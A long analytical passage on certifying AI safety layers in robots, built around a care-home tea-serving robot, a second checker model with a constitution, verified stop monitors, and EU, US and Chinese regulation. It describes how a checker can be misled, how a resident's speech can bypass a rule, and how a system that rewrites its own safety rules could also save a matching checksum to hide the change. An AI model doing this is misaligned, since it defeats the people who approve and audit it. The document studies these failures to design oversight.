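Seven situations are too few to show a low miss rate. Even with a perfect score, the checker could still miss up to 35% of unsafe commands, at 95% confidence. The test also contained no safe commands, so a checker that refused everything would have scored 7 out of 7, even though it would stop the tea round in the care home.

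### What the two models have in common

Running the safety model on a separate computer protects it from a crash or power failure in the main one, but not from mistakes that both models make for the same reason.

The most obvious shared cause of failure is the camera. If a blanket covers a resident's bandaged wrist, neither model can detect the bandage. Sermanet and colleagues stress that their design needs trustworthy inputs. They left two robots from the earlier study out of their test because those robots' models worked from text alone, and a checker without images cannot tell that a description is false. If the care-home robot's main model describes scalding tea as lukewarm, a second model that reads only this description will approve the handover, so a thermometer would be more useful than a third model.

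The base model may be the same too. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated rules in the driving test and then applied them, so the check could miss the same dangers that the constitution misses. A base model from another company would help, but both models would probably have learned from much of the same public text, which might contain few descriptions of how a person with Parkinson's disease grasps a cup.

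Finally, both models may follow the same rule text. If the constitution mentions sleeping residents but not sedated ones, two models that apply it faithfully may make the same mistake. In one configuration of the driving test, the constitution amounted to "no rules", and the checker caught only one unsafe command in seven, even with the reasoning step and the reminder. A maker could have a second team write the safety brain's rules from its own hazard analysis, though the two texts would then sometimes conflict.

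Deliberate manipulation is a shared cause as well, since whatever misleads one model may also mislead another like it.

### A simple monitor outside the model

A safeguard can be more independent if it works in a completely different way from the robot's main control system. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built one for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's main control system plans routes with methods that occasionally produce unsafe movements. A separate monitor has one rule, which is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. When it sends a stop signal, a small program between the route planner and the wheels replaces every speed command with zero.

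The monitor is simple enough that the researchers could prove how it behaves. They used model checking, an automatic search through all of a program's possible behaviours, to show that whenever the monitor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved, for a simplified version of the intercepting program, that a stop request always produces a speed of zero. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which the researchers moved during the run, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit.

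The word "eventually" is a weakness. The model checker could not handle exact times, so the proof sets no deadline. A robot moving at half a metre a second covers 5 centimetres in each tenth of a second of delay. The proof also depends on correct sensor data, so it does not help if the laser scanner fails to detect a glass door.

The prototype monitor was not fully independent either, because it used the same scanner and computer as the main control system. Benjumea and colleagues want to give it its own scanner and computer in a final version. They say the approach works where people can state the safety conditions explicitly, which is often possible in nuclear work but may not be elsewhere. Constitutional rules translated into code have the same limitation.

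In the lounge, each safeguard would detect different hazards:

| Hazard | Distance monitor | Temperature limit in the gripper | Second model with a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm is about to touch a visitor | Yes | No | Perhaps, but it may respond too late |
| The tea is scalding | No | Yes | Only from signs such as steam |
| A man who is offered a warm drink is asleep | No | No | Usually, if the camera shows his eyes |
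| A biscuit contains peanuts | No | No | Yes, if it has the ingredients and the resident's allergies |
| A blanket hides a bandaged wrist | No | No | No |

The second model is worth having for the sleeping man and the biscuit, because nothing else in the robot would detect either one. For the arm and the scalding tea, the simple devices are better, and engineers know how to calculate their failure rates. A nurse has to tell the robot about the wrist under the blanket.

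### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

Most of these safeguards end by stopping the robot, which on a fixed arm usually means cutting the power. Engineers call an immediate power cut Stop Category 0. The care-home robot has wheels, so it would stay upright, but it would still need a gripper that holds on to the cup without power and that staff can open by hand if it has trapped someone's finger.

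A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power while walking. Its safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which it can do only while its control software works. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap", because machinery standards are written as if a machine without power is harmless.

Their August 2026 study aimed to find the exact point where the usual certification methods stop working. A Unitree G1 humanoid picked up and put down a small cube beside a conveyor, in a partly enclosed space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through, covered the open side. The light curtain and an emergency-stop button were connected to a certified safety controller, which sent the robot a stop command over a wireless safety protocol. After a stop, the robot could move again only when an operator had cleared the area and confirmed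 this on a screen.

The researchers compared this chain with the Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, which has about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, or one in roughly 15,500 years. That rate meets the requirements for PL e and SIL 3. The last part of the Siemens stop is a pair of contactors that cut the power. On the humanoid, the last part is a standard onboard computer without a safety rating and the manufacturer's balancing software, and nobody has established a failure rate for either. The researchers therefore do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the whole system, although engineers could use established methods to assess everything up to the wireless link.

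They then interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting an antenna, and tested each three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This is a good sign, but twelve trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22%. The researchers left measurements of stopping distance and false alarms to a later study.

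Stopping time is also a problem. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, including up to one second for the robot to respond. Their total appears to include the longest normal wireless delay, 39 milliseconds. If the link fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, which brings the total to almost 1.3 seconds and matches the slowest trial. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the robot's workspace, even without counting any distance the robot walks towards the person.

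A sudden halt can make the robot fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. The balancing software could also fail after the robot has stopped. The researchers mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling, but its output is a probability and would not be enough for certification.

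A second model would not solve this problem. It could correctly decide that a humanoid should stop beside a resident's chair, but the robot would still depend on its balancing software to avoid falling on her.

### ISO 25785-1 and other work on humanoids

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. ISO's catalogue lists the standard as a committee draft, a stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that no publication date had been announced.

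The draft covers industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid serving tea in the lounge would need another standard, such as ISO 13482. A separate second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs. The engineering association IEEE (2025) called stability the "critical bottleneck" for humanoids and the area most urgently in need of performance measures and safety validation.

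China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报. Their suggested top speed near people is 0.5 metres a second. At that speed, a robot with the response time of the Siemens demonstration would travel roughly 60 centimetres before stopping. Most of the figures in the report concern ability. For example, a robot must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm. At that rate, it could still fail with 16 of the care home's 160 cups a day.

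周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that China's industry ministry was inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for mandatory standards, including ones on the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids.

### Refusing halfway through a task

A rule layer can create a hazard by refusing at the wrong moment. If the robot is heating soup when the second model blocks its next command, the pan stays on the stove. If it freezes while a resident is pulling at a cup of tea it is holding, the tea may spill over both of them. Benjumea and colleagues warn that their inspection robot could similarly stop next to something dangerous. They call for a fuller safety argument that defines safe states and how the robot recovers.

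A constitution should therefore say what the robot does after it refuses, and the answer depends on how far it has got:

| When the robot refuses | What it does next |
|---|---|
| Before it picks up the cup | Leaves the cup, explains why and calls a care assistant |
| While it is carrying the cup | Puts the cup on a side table out of the residents' reach, then calls |
| While a resident is taking the cup | Holds the cup still and upright, asks her to let go and calls |
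| While a pan is on a lit stove | Turns off the stove, checks that it is off and calls the kitchen staff |

The safety brain would have to allow these actions as well as block dangerous ones. If it blocked every movement of a hot cup, the robot could not put the cup down. Before starting a task, the main model should also check that it can finish or safely abandon it, because refusing to cook soup is better than starting to cook it and then refusing to stir.

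The rules should let anyone stop the robot, without requiring the model to agree, but limit who can restart it. Hartmann and colleagues list a restart interlock, which prevents a machine from starting again by itself, among the new safety functions in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. In the lounge, the equivalent would be that only a trained member of staff can restart the tea round after an emergency stop, even if a resident says "carry on".

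Handing a task over to a person needs similar detail. A care assistant who hears only "I need help" does not know whether the robot is holding a hot cup. The robot should tell her what it was doing, why it stopped and what is still dangerous, and keep the cup or pan under control until she confirms that she has taken over.

Generated constitutions can include rules about asking for help. One by Sermanet and colleagues includes the rule "I should not hesitate to activate emergency systems or seek assistance" when a situation becomes unsafe, and another requires the robot to consult human supervisors about unfamiliar tasks. But these rules do not specify whom the robot should call, how long it should wait or what it should do if nobody comes. The care home could add a rule that the robot calls the assistant on duty, tries the nurses' station if there is no reply within one minute, and accepts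 no new tasks until someone answers.

Even a detailed constitution cannot guarantee that the robot will finish removing a hazard, because the certified control layer can interrupt it at any time. If a cook steps close to the arm as it reaches to turn off the stove, the certified stop halts the arm and the pan stays on the heat. The stop is correct because the arm might have hit the cook, so the kitchen needs a stove that switches itself off.

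## Does an approval survive a change of model, text or site?

An approval under the safety standards applies to one configuration, meaning a stated combination of hardware, software, settings and use. After a change, someone has to check how much of the approval still holds. For example, if a care home buys a stove with an automatic switch-off, its kitchen becomes safer, but the conditions under which an assessor approved the robot have changed, and nobody has checked whether the robot can work the new controls.

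### Keeping the robot as approved

Configuration control starts with a list of the exact version of every part, program and setting that the assessor examined. Nobody may change an item on the list without permission. Before a modification, IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis, in which engineers work out which safety functions the change could affect. If the arm gets new brakes, they recalculate its stopping distance and validate the stopping function again, but they probably don't need to revalidate the battery cut-out. Because modifications often have side effects, they also rerun some old tests on functions that should not have changed, which is called regression testing.

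An impact analysis depends on knowing how the parts are connected. A wiring diagram can show that the brakes have no link to the battery cut-out, but a foundation model has no such diagram. The model uses the same weights to apply the rules about hot drinks, peanuts and sleeping residents, so an engineer can't rule out that retraining has changed how it applies any of them.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a quick way to check safety parameters, such as a speed limit. Hartmann and colleagues report that both parts now contain requirements for configuring these parameters and for verifying them with checksums and identifiers. Part 2 also requires protection against unauthorised changes. The 2011 edition had no specific requirements of this kind.

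A checksum is a number calculated from a file's contents. A very simple one adds up the standard computer codes of the letters, which gives 331 for "hot" and 337 for "not". Real checksums also depend on the order of the letters, and a common 32-bit type misses only about one in 4.3 billion random changes. The engineer records the checksum after validation. If a technician gets the same number a year later, the speed limit is almost certainly still the one the engineer tested.

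A checksum works for a speed limit because the controller treats 250 millimetres a second the same way every time. Adding one to a constitution would be easy, since that is also a text file, but it would show only that the words are the same, and the model could still apply them differently.

### Protecting the settings from intruders

Someone who deliberately alters a file can also replace its checksum with one that matches. The 2025 edition therefore requires robot makers and integrators to assess cyber threats. Where a threat could create a risk, the measures include secure interfaces, user authentication and encrypted communication. The integrator must also tell the user about firewalls, recovery plans and necessary updates.

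From January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), the consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation, also requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. A log of later versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

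A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to turn the protection requirements into technical ones. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026. The Commission did not foresee a delay to the legal requirements, despite requests for one in many position papers.

These measures would help against a visitor who used the care home's Wi-Fi to delete the hot-drink rule. They would not stop a resident from getting the robot to ignore the rule by talking to it, because the robot is supposed to accept speech and her words don't change any files. Security updates also conflict with validation, because the maker has to either leave a known weakness open while it tests the update or install the update before testing is finished.

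### Who may edit the constitution

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for system integrators, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The manufacturer is responsible for the robot and its built-in safety functions. The integrator is responsible for the application, which includes the objects the robot handles, its task program and the machines around it. The user is the organisation responsible for operating the robot, and the operators are the people who work with it.

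Users have duties too, such as training staff and following the security instructions. A US standard published in 2026 specifically covers their role in the daily operation of industrial mobile robots, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

ISO 10218 does not apply in the care home's lounge, but its division of duties is a useful model. The care home would be the user, and its supplier would be the integrator. The standard has no separate role for the company that trains the foundation model, although one of that company's updates could change the robot's behaviour more than anything the care home does.

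A constitution is most like a task program, so it would be the integrator's responsibility. But if the manager had to wait for the supplier to validate a line about a resident's broken wrist, the resident would be in danger until then.

One solution is to divide the text. The maker would own the general rules, such as "never obstruct the emergency stop", and the supplier would own the rules it had validated for the lounge, including the one about hot drinks. The care home would own a form with facts about each resident. A separate checksum for each part would show an inspector whose part had changed.

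The form should offer fixed choices, such as "hot drinks: yes, no, ask a nurse". In a free-text box, the manager might write that a resident "likes her tea very hot and hates waiting". The checksums of the locked rules would still match, but the model might give her preference more weight than her tremor. The supplier should be responsible for the text as a whole because it validates the whole application. It can accept that responsibility only if it decides what the care home may enter.

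### One word of a rule

Suppose care assistants, tired of the robot's refusals, persuade the manager to change "hot" to "boiling", so that the rule reads "do not hand a boiling drink to someone who may be unable to hold it". Tea at 60 °C can scald but is not boiling, so a model that applies the rule literally will hand it over. Another model may guess what the staff meant and still refuse.

A checksum detects this edit, but it also changes when someone corrects a spelling mistake, so it does not show whether an edit matters.

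To find out, the supplier can keep a set of recorded scenes with answers approved by a nurse. It runs the old and new texts on the same scenes with the same model, and the nurse reviews every scene where the decision changes. If 300 scenes are representative of the tea round and no decision changes, the supplier can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the edit affects fewer than 1% of decisions. That could still be one or two of the 160 drinks the robot serves each day.

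The supplier should also run the old text twice. If the model gives different answers to the same text in 2% of scenes, a 2% difference between the two texts may be due to chance. And the scenes have to cover more than tea, because the model reads all the rules together. After reading that only boiling drinks are dangerous, it might become less careful with hot soup.

### An update of the hosted model

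If the developer replaces the model on its servers but keeps the same text, the constitution's checksum still matches. But the same text can affect different models differently. For example, the six rules that Sermanet and colleagues tested on hospital cases helped Gemini 1.5 Pro about twice as much as they helped GPT-4 Turbo.

The supplier can't calculate a checksum for weights stored on another company's servers. It can record the model's version name, but this helps only if the developer changes the name whenever the behaviour might change. New filters, hidden instructions or server software could change the model's answers without a change of name. A model that runs on the robot avoids most of this problem, because the supplier can checksum its weights and decide when to replace them.

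A better average score does not show that the new model is safer for everyone. Suppose the old model misses 20 of 4,000 unsafe handovers in a test and the new one misses 10. If the old model handled eight of those 10 correctly, the update has introduced eight new failures, which might all involve the same resident.

The supplier therefore has to repeat every test that depends on the model, including the trials with each vulnerable resident. If new models kept coming out as quickly as Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed Gemini Robotics 2, these eight-day trials alone would take up about 8% of the care home's time.

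The new model could first run in the background while the old one controls the robot. Staff could then compare the two models' decisions without exposing residents to the new model's mistakes. But when the models disagree, this would not show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new one. For example, if the new model would have asked a resident to sit up before taking the cup, the log would not contain her reply.

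### A new kitchen

The care home can refit its kitchen without changing the robot's rules, model or safety settings, so every checksum will still match. Suppose the new kitchen has insulated cups with lids. The lids hide the steam that the model uses to recognise a hot drink. The insulation keeps the outside of the cup cool, so the gripper's temperature sensor may measure 35 °C when the tea inside is at 80 °C.

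The new cups have disabled both safeguards against scalding, a common-cause failure that affects a certified control as much as a learned rule. The supplier has to repeat the temperature tests with the new cups and probably move the sensor to where it can measure the drink. It also has to test the route out of the kitchen and the robot's use of the new stove. It could reuse most of its evidence on recognising sleeping residents if the lounge and its lighting are unchanged.

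In a factory, the standard would give the integrator a reason to look for such problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that the list of tasks to consider in the risk assessment has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes application changes and reinstallation. In the care home, the person who orders cups may not know that they affect the robot. The supplier should therefore list the purchases and building work that it needs to be told about in advance.

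### An amendment written overnight

A model that amends rules without a human editor might respond to several complaints about refusals by adding "unless the resident says that she can hold it". This exception would help residents with steady hands, but it would also let a resident with dementia get a dangerous cup by saying that she can hold it.

Someone can detect the amendment by comparing the file's current checksum with the one recorded at approval. But if the amending program is allowed to save a new approved checksum, the two will match again, and the match will show only that the program saved the file correctly.

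The supplier has to test each amendment written by a program as it would test a person's edit, and it also has to test the program itself. It should compare each new text with both the previous version and the one the assessor approved. If ten amendments each change 1% of decisions, the final text could change up to 10% of the decisions made under the approved one.

The simplest precaution is to treat amendments as suggestions. The system can write them overnight, but the robot keeps using the approved text until the supplier has tested a suggestion and a person has accepted it.

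### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's old Machinery Directive gave little guidance on which changes required a new conformity assessment. Manufacturers, integrators and safety experts had to judge this for themselves, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. A drafting text reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) lists among concerns about the old law software updates that affect a machine's behaviour after sale.

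The new regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the machine is sold or first used, that is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". To qualify, the change must affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing a risk. It must also require either a new guard or protective device that involves modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

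Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They must carry out the required conformity assessment and declare that the machine meets the law. The exemption for private individuals who modify a machine for their own use does not cover a care home.

All four changes to the care-home robot could fall outside this definition:

| Change | Why it may not count as a substantial modification |
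|---|---|
| The care home changes "hot" to "boiling" | Restoring the word removes the added risk without a new protective device |
| The maker moves to a newer model | The maker planned the update |
| The care home refits its kitchen | Nobody has modified the robot |
| The system amends a rule | The maker designed it to do so |

A heated tray that needed its own sensor connected to the safety controller would be a clearer case. The definition fits hardware changes better than changes to a model's input.

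Under broader provisions, importers and distributors take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who rewrote the hot-drink rule could therefore become the legal manufacturer, while a care home that made the same edit might not.

The regulation also requires control systems to prevent the machine or its operators from changing "settings or rules" in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. It is unclear whether "rules" includes sentences in a prompt. If it does, the maker would probably have to lock most of the constitution, because no filter can reliably identify every dangerous edit.

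Official guidance has not settled these questions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026. One covers protection against corruption and parts of the requirements for control systems, but not the provision on settings and rules. None covers substantial modification, and the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch industry brochure, advises owners and employers to document changes thoroughly and assess the risks.

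### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device regulators can also approve software changes in advance. Since a law passed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, and the maker can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. For example, a maker of software that reads X-rays might get permission to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, as long as the retrained version still finds a stated share of tumours in a stated test.

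In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker must say whether software will make the changes automatically and whether they will differ between sites. The FDA recommends that the maker plan a limited number of specific changes that it can verify and validate. The device's intended use must stay the same.

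Under the EU definition, a change that the machine maker has planned is not a substantial modification, so makers have a reason to write similar plans. But the definition does not require anyone outside the company to approve the plan.

For the tea round, a plan might look like this:

| Planned change | Condition for using it |
|---|---|
| A nurse marks another resident as "no hot drinks" | The robot confirms the entry and refuses a test request for her |
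| The supplier adds a condition to the coded rule for releasing a cup | Tests of every combination of conditions, and of what the robot does after refusing |
| The supplier rewords a rule that the model interprets | No new dangerous decisions in the recorded scenes, then supervised trials in the lounge |
| The supplier replaces the model | All tests of the rule layer again, including trials with each vulnerable resident |

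The second change is easy to approve in advance because its effect is limited. If the robot may release a cup of tea only when a nurse has cleared the resident, the resident has answered, and her grip is firm, adding "and she is sitting upright" can only make it let go in fewer situations. This is not guaranteed when a model interprets the rule, because "check that she is sitting upright" might lead the robot to hand tea to anyone who is upright, including a woman with a severe tremor.

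The most serious objection to a change plan for constitutions is that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effects on a model's decisions. A regulator can approve a future change if it knows roughly how far the effects can reach, but here it would have to rely almost entirely on the tests in the plan. A maker that can keep trying will eventually pass those tests by luck. A version that misses one unsafe handover in 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. If the maker tries 20 such versions, each with new trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

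Supporters of such plans can reply that the regulator could limit the number of attempts and require the maker to report every failure. The regulator could also keep some test scenes secret and require the maker to restore the old version if problems appear. These are good conditions, but the maker can restore the old version only if the developer still offers the old model.

A plan would therefore work well for changes to the list of residents and the coded conditions. For rewordings and new models, it could spare the maker an application to the regulator, but the maker would still have to do nearly all the testing.

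The maker may still be able to keep the rest of its approval. The European Commission has confirmed that certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, and that a supplementary certificate can cover just the new requirements on AI or cyber-safety. A similar arrangement could let assessors recheck the rule layer after a model update without repeating their work on the arm's certified stop, as long as the new model cannot change the stop's settings or the conditions it was designed for.

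## What the law asks and what evidence a regulator would need

A rule layer needs an initial approval before assessors can recheck it after an update. In the EU, whether the maker can approve it alone or needs an outside body depends on the meaning of a phrase that the Machinery Regulation does not define. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

### Who checks the machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires the maker of any machine to assess its risks, design it to meet a list of health and safety requirements, and record the evidence in a technical file. The maker then signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, which the machine needs before anyone can sell it in the EU. Most machines go through self-declaration, in which nobody outside the company checks the evidence beforehand. The maker must keep the file for at least ten years in case an authority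 asks for it.

An annex lists products that need stricter assessment. Makers of products in Part B, such as portable chainsaws and devices that detect people, can still self-declare, but only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Makers of products in Part A must always use a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The notified body can examine the design, inspect each machine, or approve and monitor the maker's quality system.

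Harmonised standards are those the EU cites in its Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements they cover. In April 2026, the European Commission was finishing a review of about 670 existing standards and planned to restrict some where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. The maker of the care-home robot might therefore gain the presumption for the arm's certified stop but not for the rule layer.

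New standards on AI have been slow to appear. According to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission asked for standards on AI-powered safety features in January 2025, with the most urgent work due in January 2026. Three months after the request, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines used AI for safety. But makers may be avoiding that use partly because they have no standard to follow.

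A maker can still sell a machine without a harmonised standard if the technical file shows that the machine meets the law. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

### Does a fixed model evolve?

Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A second entry covers machines with such a system built in, for which the notified body has to examine only that system.

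A foundation model uses machine learning, but whether it ensures a safety function depends on the rest of the robot. If nothing else prevents scalds, the hot-drink rule meets the regulation's definition of a safety function, because it is a protective measure whose failure increases the risk. If a certified temperature limit prevents scalds, the maker can argue that the rule is only an extra precaution.

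"Self-evolving" is harder to interpret. If the model's weights never change after sale and the constitution is locked, the system does not evolve in the everyday sense. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the law would hardly need both terms. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, also exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving".

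In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, written for the testing company Intertek, Browne (2025) acknowledges that most models stop learning once they are in use, but argues that behaviour learned in training can still count as self-evolving. On this broader reading, Intertek expects the stricter rules to cover most machine-learning components.

The recitals also give this view some support. The European Union justifies outside assessment by citing the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a fixed foundation model can have all of these. The exclusion describes software programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A model that decides who "may be unable to hold" a cup does not fit that description well.

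The narrow reading fits the words better, and the broad one fits the reasons for the law better. For a system that is really fixed, the narrow reading seems slightly more likely to prevail, but many robots will not be that fixed:

| Design of the care-home robot | Probable route |
|---|---|
| A certified temperature limit prevents scalds, and the rule layer is an extra | Self-declaration |
| A fixed model with a locked constitution alone prevents scalds | Disputed |
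| The robot stores notes about residents and uses them in later safety decisions | Probably a notified body, even if the weights are fixed |
| The system rewrites its own safety rules overnight | Notified body |

Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, so the Commission's guide will not settle the matter even when it is finished. A cautious maker would go to a notified body.

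The narrow reading is odd because a chainsaw maker who departs from the harmonised standard needs a notified body, while a robot maker whose fixed model alone decides who receives scalding tea might not. A maker who self-declares must still meet the same safety requirements. The regulation requires that errors in any control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and a rule layer that misses one unsafe handover in 200 would probably not meet that requirement on its own.

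### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act originally applied its own requirements to high-risk AI in machinery, alongside the machinery rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly, because the two sets of rules might overlap. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a maker will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

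The Machinery Regulation is meant to restore the requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity.

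Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because workers can be seriously injured or killed when AI that protects them fails. The new requirements may be as strict as the old ones, since the law calls for a consistent level of protection. They are also due on the same date to which the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products. But for just over eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, neither law will impose these detailed requirements on a robot's rule layer.

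The dispute about fixed models could also affect the requirements due in 2028. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs third-party assessment. If a fixed rule layer does not need assessment by a notified body, those requirements may not apply to it.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE marking for robots. Its workplace safety law requires employers to protect employees from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces the law, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on this duty and on general rules, such as those on machine guards. These requirements protect the care assistants but not the residents, who are not employees.

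Voluntary standards provide more detail. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American version of ISO 10218, so it is written for industrial robots. Its publisher, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), also directs much of its advice at factories. In *Q&A* (Mattalian, 2026), for example, an A3 leader discusses what manufacturers should consider before adding new systems. UL 3300 fits the lounge better because it covers service, education and entertainment robots, among others. Buyers and insurers can insist on such standards, and a court may consider them after an injury. An American maker might therefore not have to defend its evidence for the hot-drink rule until after someone has been scalded.

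China's six humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027. One is a general part; four cover perception, decision and planning, movement, and handling objects; and the sixth is a specification for a simulation platform. The newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报) illustrates them with a robot that picks up a cup of water, walks two metres and hands it to a seated person. The standard on decision and planning requires the robot to extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy. China had no comparable international standard to base it on.

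A care-home robot that serves 160 drinks a day and needs one piece of information for each could be wrong about eight of them a day at 95% accuracy. A drafter of the standards describes the figures as minimums. They also measure how well the robot handles information, and a robot could correctly detect a cup and a seated man without considering whether he should have the drink. The simulation platform may be more useful to a safety regulator because it can test different companies' robots in the same scenes under the same rules.

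China has proposed going much further. A draft plan calls for at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, on subjects that include testing, safety governance and ethics (Yan, 2026, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*). The plan would also give each humanoid robot a unique identifier, which would help investigators link incidents involving the same machine.

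None of these laws or standards sets out how a maker could justify relying on a rule that a model interprets. A regulator could fill this gap by requiring an evidence file based on precedents from several industries. Each part of the file would need an acceptance test that the robot could fail.

### Limits, hazards and the risk reduction claimed

The file starts with the limits of use. The care-home robot serves drinks to forty residents in one lounge, collects them from one kitchen, and does nothing else. According to Le Fil Robotique, the rules that apply to a robot depend on its actual use, so buyers have to define where it will work, what it will do and whom it will meet. The Machinery Regulation provides a precedent by barring machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space".

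To test the limits, the assessor bypasses the model and sends commands for things the robot can physically do but should not, such as picking up secateurs or driving into the garden. Software outside the model must refuse all of these commands. There is no rule on how narrow a "defined task" has to be, and if "helping residents" counts as one, the limit excludes almost nothing.

The next piece of evidence is the hazard log, whose precedent is the risk assessment in ISO 12100. IBF Solutions reports that the draft revision of that standard covers unintended self-developing behaviour by AI. The assessor picks 20 hazards at random and traces each to its rule and test, then picks 20 rules and traces each back to its hazard, and fails the file if any link is broken.

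A method used in wildlife counts and software inspections can roughly estimate how many hazards this leaves unlisted. A nurse and an outside engineer search for hazards separately. Suppose the nurse finds 30, the engineer finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The engineer found 60% of the hazards the nurse found. If the engineer's 24 are also 60% of all hazards, there are about 40 in total. Together they found 36, so about four remain unlisted.

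The estimate is probably too low, because both people will tend to miss the same obscure hazards. It is still useful, since an estimate of 20 missing hazards would show that the search was far from complete. No machinery standard sets an acceptable number of missing hazards.

In the third part, the maker states how much risk reduction it claims for the rule layer, separately for each hazard. As a precedent, chemical plants can claim a factor of up to ten for ordinary controls. For warm spills, the care-home robot's maker might claim a factor of three, which would reduce 44 spills a year to about 15.

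The assessor then repeats the risk calculation as if the rule layer did nothing. The risk from every hazard that could cause serious injury must still be acceptable. The risk of scalds is acceptable if the certified temperature limit works. But only the rule layer protects a resident with a peanut allergy, so the robot must not serve peanut biscuits unless the maker adds another safeguard, such as limiting the robot to sealed packets that a nurse has scanned against the resident's record. Machinery standards do not yet allow a maker to claim even the factor of three.

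### Tests and independence

Test results need confidence bounds as well as scores, as in reliability testing, and stronger claims need more trials. To support a claim that the layer cuts unsafe handovers by a factor of three, it must miss fewer than one in three with each vulnerable resident. Eight independent trials without a miss show this with 95% confidence. A factor of ten takes about 30 such trials. The assessor, rather than the maker, should choose the scenes, and the maker should report every attempt, including failed ones.

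The trials must also include residents who can hold a cup, because otherwise a robot that refuses everyone would pass. Sixty trials without a needless refusal would show that the robot wrongly refuses fewer than about 5% of safe handovers.

Pass marks without confidence bounds can mislead. A robot that picks up a rigid object in 18 of 20 attempts reaches China's 90% mark, but its true success rate could be as low as 72%. There is still no agreement on which scenes to use to test a rule such as the one about hot drinks, or on how similar two trials can be before they count as one.

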